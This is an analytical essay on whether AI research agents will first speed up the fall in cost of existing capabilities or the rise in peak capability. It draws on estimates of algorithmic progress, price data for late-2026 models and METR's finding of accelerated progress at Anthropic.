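The growth models use one quantity, A, for the quality of AI software, but better algorithms can raise efficiency or peak capability, and one can improve without the other.

For any single ability, peak capability has to rise first, because nobody can cut the cost of something that no system can do. A flagship model usually reaches a new level at a high price, and cheaper models match it some months later. The useful question is therefore whether agents first speed up the rise in peak capability or the fall in cost. Answering it requires a baseline for each trend from before agents did much research, and a later break from that baseline attributable to the agents.

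### Why efficiency might come first

Agents do best where results are easy to score, which favours efficiency over peak capability. Efficiency gains also take effect sooner. A company can deploy a faster kernel or a scheduling rule once it passes its tests, as Google did with the ones AlphaEvolve found, but a better training method doesn't benefit users until the next model is ready.

Some of this work requires few new ideas. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* points out that models often train successfully despite bugs in their training software. An agent that found and fixed those bugs could speed up training noticeably.

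Interviews with researchers also suggest that agents are better suited to this kind of work than to choosing what to scale up. OpenAI staff told the company that agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that people must check before using it at scale, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* adds that staff think they judge the quality of code, data and scientific writing better than agents do. Poor judgement matters much less in a kernel search, where a bad idea wastes a few minutes, than when a company commits its chips to a single large run. These are opinions from one company, though, and nobody asked the staff which trend they expected agents to speed up first.

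Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, makes a broader version of the argument in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. He assumes that AI research consists largely of optimising complicated software, running experiments on training and building interfaces, and that much of this is software engineering. If so, companies can automate much of it with models that are competent but not brilliant. Sceptics expect diminishing returns, since each tenfold increase in compute may remove only nine-tenths of a model's remaining errors. Optimists reply that many easy gains in algorithmic efficiency remain. Ball cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that human researchers at a single laboratory achieve roughly a fourfold gain each year.

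At Amodei's rate, better algorithms have the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute about every 20 months. If agents doubled the yearly gain from fourfold to eightfold, a tenfold gain would take about 13 months.

Ball doesn't know which of two futures to expect. In one, progress speeds up but doesn't change in kind. In the other, AI systems make fundamental discoveries that people did not design. In his illustration of this second future, a new ability comes first and a 99% price cut follows. His essay therefore supports the view that efficiency is a promising target for agents, but not that it must improve first.

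Small efficiency tasks are much easier to measure than improvements to the largest models, as OpenAI's tests for AI self-improvement show. Zvi Mowshowitz lists the five used for GPT-6.2 Astra. In one, the model has to write a faster kernel, and in another it has to shorten the training of a small language model. The other three cover finding the cause of failed experiments, improving a trained model on a fixed budget, and machine-learning competitions. Mowshowitz notes a very large jump on the small-model training test. None of the five tests whether the model can raise the performance of OpenAI's largest models, which would take an enormous training run. Companies are therefore likely to detect agents' progress on efficiency first, even if agents are progressing just as fast on capability.

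The efficiency-first argument also has trouble explaining why OpenAI's agents do so poorly on inference and serving code.

### Turning savings into capability

Even if agents improve efficiency first, a laboratory can use the savings for research. Suppose it uses 300 chips to run research agents and 600 for experiments. An agent then finds a way to halve the computing power needed for inference. The laboratory can run the same number of agents on 150 chips and save the other 150, which leaves the pace of research unchanged. It can also move the 150 saved chips to experiments, or keep all 300 on agents and run twice as many.

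The effect on research depends on how labour (L) and experiments (E) combine. In the growth model with experiments, research effort is L^a · E^(1 − a). Suppose agents do all the labour and a is one-third.

- Moving the saved chips to experiments gives 1.25 times as much compute for experiments and 1.25^(2/3) ≈ 1.16 times as much research effort.
- Doubling the number of agents gives 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26 times as much.

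If research advances in proportion to effort, the second choice shortens a 12-month programme to about nine and a half months. But if doubling the number of agents gets only 1.4 times as much done because they duplicate work, research effort rises by 12%, and the chips are better used for experiments. The benefit can also be small on any one task. Going from 100 separate agents to 200 raises the expected best score by only 0.24 standard deviations, according to the formula for the best of N attempts.

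A gain in training efficiency can raise the peak more directly. Suppose agents make training three times as efficient, and the laboratory has set aside 100 units of compute for its next model. It could train the model it had planned with about 33 units. If it uses all 100, it gets what 300 units would have bought with the old methods. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, an extra point takes roughly 15% more effective compute, so the threefold gain is worth

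ln 3 / ln 1.15 ≈ 7.9 points,

which is about seven months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. The laboratory could also split the gain. By using 58 units, it would save 42% of the compute and still gain about four points. All of these figures assume that the method works as well in the full run as it did in the agents' tests, and the higher score arrives only when the run is finished.

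OpenAI's records suggest that the company would quickly find other uses for compute that agents saved. When it restricted work on Astra in August, researchers quickly moved most of the freed chips to other models. OpenAI concludes that compute affected by new controls "remains valuable and flexible" and will go to other research.

Competition may direct some of the savings to customers instead. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* describes growing pressure on OpenAI from cheaper models such as DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI expects automated research to lower the cost of advanced intelligence, among other benefits. Whether efficiency or peak capability appears to rise first will depend on whether a company passes on its savings or spends them on a larger model.

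### Prices, algorithms and the capability index

The price of a fixed level of performance was falling fast before agents did much research. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the price of using a model that matched GPT-3.5 on a test of general knowledge fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. Prices also depend on chips, competition and profit margins, so this fall doesn't measure better algorithms alone.

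Researchers can avoid those effects by measuring the compute needed to train a model to a given standard. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential 2012 model, had fallen 97.7% by 2019. Human researchers achieved this improvement, which averages about 1.7-fold a year.

Estimates for language models vary much more. Ho and colleagues (2024) found a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, note that correcting for a possible bias could reduce the total about tenfold, leaving a gain of roughly twofold a year. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025.

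Much of the difference comes from what each estimate includes. Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to data from hundreds of language models to separate the effect of better pre-training methods from that of more compute. Scher looked for the least training compute any model had used to reach a given score, and included gains from post-training. A later developer can copy published methods or train on a stronger model's answers, which reduces the compute needed to catch up but doesn't help the leader in the same way.

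*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, acknowledges that better algorithms may reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than they extend the frontier, and that effective compute does not distinguish between the two. Even the highest estimate of algorithmic progress could therefore be right for matching existing capabilities but far too high for progress at the frontier.

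The capability index supports this reading. A rise of 14 points a year corresponds to about a sevenfold increase in effective compute (1.15^14 ≈ 7.1). If algorithms improved threefold, hardware and everything else contributed a factor of about 2.4. If algorithms at the frontier had improved 60-fold, the index would have risen by about 29 points a year with no additional hardware. Even OpenAI's version of the index shows a rise of only 16.4 points a year.

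These series still can't show whether efficiency or capability rose first, partly because researchers often calculate efficiency from capability scores. Cunningham and colleagues explain the usual method, which treats measured capability (C) as algorithm quality (A) multiplied by training compute (T). Since nobody can observe A directly, researchers calculate it as C/T. Economists estimate productivity similarly, as the output that labour and capital don't explain. If a model scores higher than its training compute would predict, measured efficiency and measured capability rise at the same time.

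A break in a trend may also have a cause other than agents. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. Epoch attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first of these models came out in 2024, but the median OpenAI researcher was still making only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026. Reasoning models also show that a company can raise peak capability by having a model reason for longer, which uses more tokens and makes each answer more expensive.

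### Cheaper models in late 2026

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was another advance at a higher price. It cost 50% more to run than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks, according to Tom's Hardware. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI released two models that improved on it in different ways. The table gives Artificial Analysis scores for each model at its highest reasoning setting, as reported in Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

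| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | About 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | $1.01 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | $4.00 |

GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra, the September flagship, at about a sixth of the cost. Most of the saving comes from the price per token. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for the new Sol, a fifth of what it charged for Astra. If the two models used tokens in the same way, Sol would cost about $1.25 per task. The rest of the saving is fairly small and could come from shorter answers or from a larger discount on input that OpenAI's servers have already processed.

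OpenAI charged the same token prices for November's Sol as it had for GPT-6.1 Sol, but the November model matched the older flagship's performance. Customers gain from this, but it doesn't show why OpenAI can sell the model so cheaply. Sol may be smaller, the serving software may be faster, or OpenAI may be accepting a lower profit.

GPT-6.2 Astra's score rose by about five points while its cost per task fell by 36%. OpenAI had cut its prices for input and output by 20%, and for reused input by 60%, so using fewer tokens has to account for only part of the drop in cost. The company had a commercial reason to cut prices, because Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had already passed GPT-6 Astra on this index and was cheaper per token at its launch.

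OpenAI reports larger savings in its own comparisons. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that the new Astra beat the old one by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. It also claims a 5.5-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost.

The comparison with Fable isn't like for like, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI ran Astra at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, while Fable ran at its maximum, which probably raised Fable's cost. Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, but Fable's covers 113 because the leaderboard dropped nine in which a fallback model had taken over. Fable 5.2 scores higher than Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, 65 to 62, so a buyer who needs the best performance could still prefer the more expensive model.

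Claude Opus 5.5 gives weaker evidence about cost. It scored 58 in September on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 53 for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earlier that month. This is a higher peak, but the score alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from better algorithms and how much from a larger budget. Anthropic's estimate of its pace in the model's system card also measures capability, not cost.

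None of these published gains is linked to a specific contribution by agents. Some pre-training researchers credited Codex with contributing to the ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra, but they did not say how many points or dollars those ideas were worth. Google could be more specific about AlphaEvolve because it knew which kernel the system had changed and how much training time the change saved. OpenAI could measure agents' contributions to a new model by training smaller versions with and without each change that came from an agent. Until a company publishes such a test, cheaper models are evidence that efficiency is rising, but not that agents are the cause.

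### Is AI already speeding up the frontier?

Amodei thinks AI is already speeding up progress at the frontier. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He also urged companies to improve "the capabilities of AI models" more slowly, as quoted by KSL. He was concerned that safety measures could not keep up with new capabilities, so a fall in the cost of existing models would not explain his request.

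Amodei has evidence that outsiders lack, but he also has an interest in how investors see his company, which was preparing to go public. The best independent support for his claim is METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, probably mostly because of AI. METR's plausible range for the speedup on well-specified tasks is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

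This evidence seems to contradict the efficiency-first view, because the acceleration appeared in a measure of capability. No one has published a comparable estimate of whether Anthropic's costs began to fall faster over the same period, but METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. If the extra progress came from better methods, each unit of compute was producing more capability than before, which is also a gain in efficiency. Anthropic seems to have used at least part of that gain to train stronger models.

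By a rough calculation, algorithms would have to improve about 17-fold a year to produce a pace 1.9 times the old rate. This assumes that the old rate was the industry's 14 points a year, with algorithms improving threefold a year and everything else contributing 2.4-fold. The faster pace would be about 27 points a year, which corresponds to a 41-fold increase in effective compute, and everything else would still contribute only 2.4-fold of that. A jump that large is a reason for caution. The index may exaggerate progress on work that is easy to check, as METR warns, or an extra point may not always take 15% more effective compute.

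Other explanations could account for part of the acceleration. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists chance, catching up with competitors, and an unusually large rise in training compute for Claude Mythos, which would bring forward progress that was coming later anyway. Internal data that METR later accessed makes the compute explanation less likely for the whole period, but not for Mythos alone.

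Long training runs may also delay the peak less than the efficiency-first argument assumes. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Anthropic therefore had several chances in four months to put new methods into a model, and outsiders who see only public releases learn of its progress late. The three models may have shared much of their training or differed in size, so a complete run may still take longer than a month.

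Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant and that fully autonomous contributions are still rare. An assistant can help raise peak capability even if it can't choose the aims of a large run, because people still make that choice. Agents' poor judgement is therefore weaker evidence that progress at the frontier will be slow. METR also saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would place a major limit on progress over the next 12 months. But Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the possible limits changed several times during the review.

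### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

Efficiency and peak capability are harder to distinguish when an improvement helps large models most. *GATE* gives the example of an innovation that halves the compute needed to train a tiny model but cuts it tenfold for an enormous one. A researcher who tested it only on the tiny model would miss most of its value.

Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the progress in language models may have been of this kind. They first changed one component of a small Transformer at a time to measure how much compute each improvement saved. Most cut compute by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying their separate effects predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, an older design, but using them together gave a 7.9-fold gain. At small scale, the researchers could explain less than 100-fold of the 22,000-fold gain, even with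 estimates for innovations they had not tested.

They then trained models of several sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time, grew with the amount of training. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Later refinements to the Transformer, such as better ways of representing word order, saved about the same proportion of compute at every model size.

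The other gain that depended on scale came from better dividing the training budget between a larger model and more text. An influential 2020 rule put too much of the budget into larger models. A 2022 correction, called Chinchilla scaling after the model that demonstrated it, made little difference to small training runs but more to large ones.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results and accounted for a 3,360-fold gain over LSTMs at the scale of 2023 models. The move to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and the new division of the budget contributed a factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, which gives every doubling equal weight.

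The calculation extrapolates a long way, from experiments whose largest Transformer had 29 million weights to the leading models of 2023, which were thousands of times larger. It also assumes that developers followed the two rules for dividing their budgets, and it leaves out better training data because the available estimates are so uncertain. The experiments give good evidence that the advantage over LSTMs grows within the tested range, but they don't establish its exact size in 2023.

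When a new design's advantage depends on scale, growth in compute can also look like continuing algorithmic progress. Suppose the new design's advantage over an old one doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so the measured advantage would grow by a factor of about 1.5 a year, even if nobody discovered anything after the first year. If the new design were the reference instead of the old one, measured progress over the same period would be zero. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that any measured rate of progress depends heavily on the model chosen as the reference.

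This weakens the assumption that agents can find the most valuable efficiency gains with small experiments. Many of the changes from Karpathy's autoresearch could be like the later refinements to the Transformer, which help at every model size but improve efficiency only modestly. To find an advance as large as the Transformer itself, an agent would have to test candidates at several sizes and notice that one improves faster as it grows. Such a candidate might lose to a well-tuned older design in a single five-minute run.

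Some improvements raise peak capability and efficiency together. For example, a design might save no compute on a small model but 90% on a very large one. It would do little for a company that wants to serve today's small models more cheaply, but it could let a company about to train its largest model yet reach a level of capability it couldn't afford before. The result would look like a new peak, although a gain in efficiency caused it.

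Agents are most likely to improve efficiency without raising peak capability when they speed up a model that is already trained. A faster kernel doesn't change what the model can do, so at first it only makes the model faster and cheaper to run. Improvements to training can raise peak capability as soon as a company uses them in its next large training run, provided they still work at that scale.
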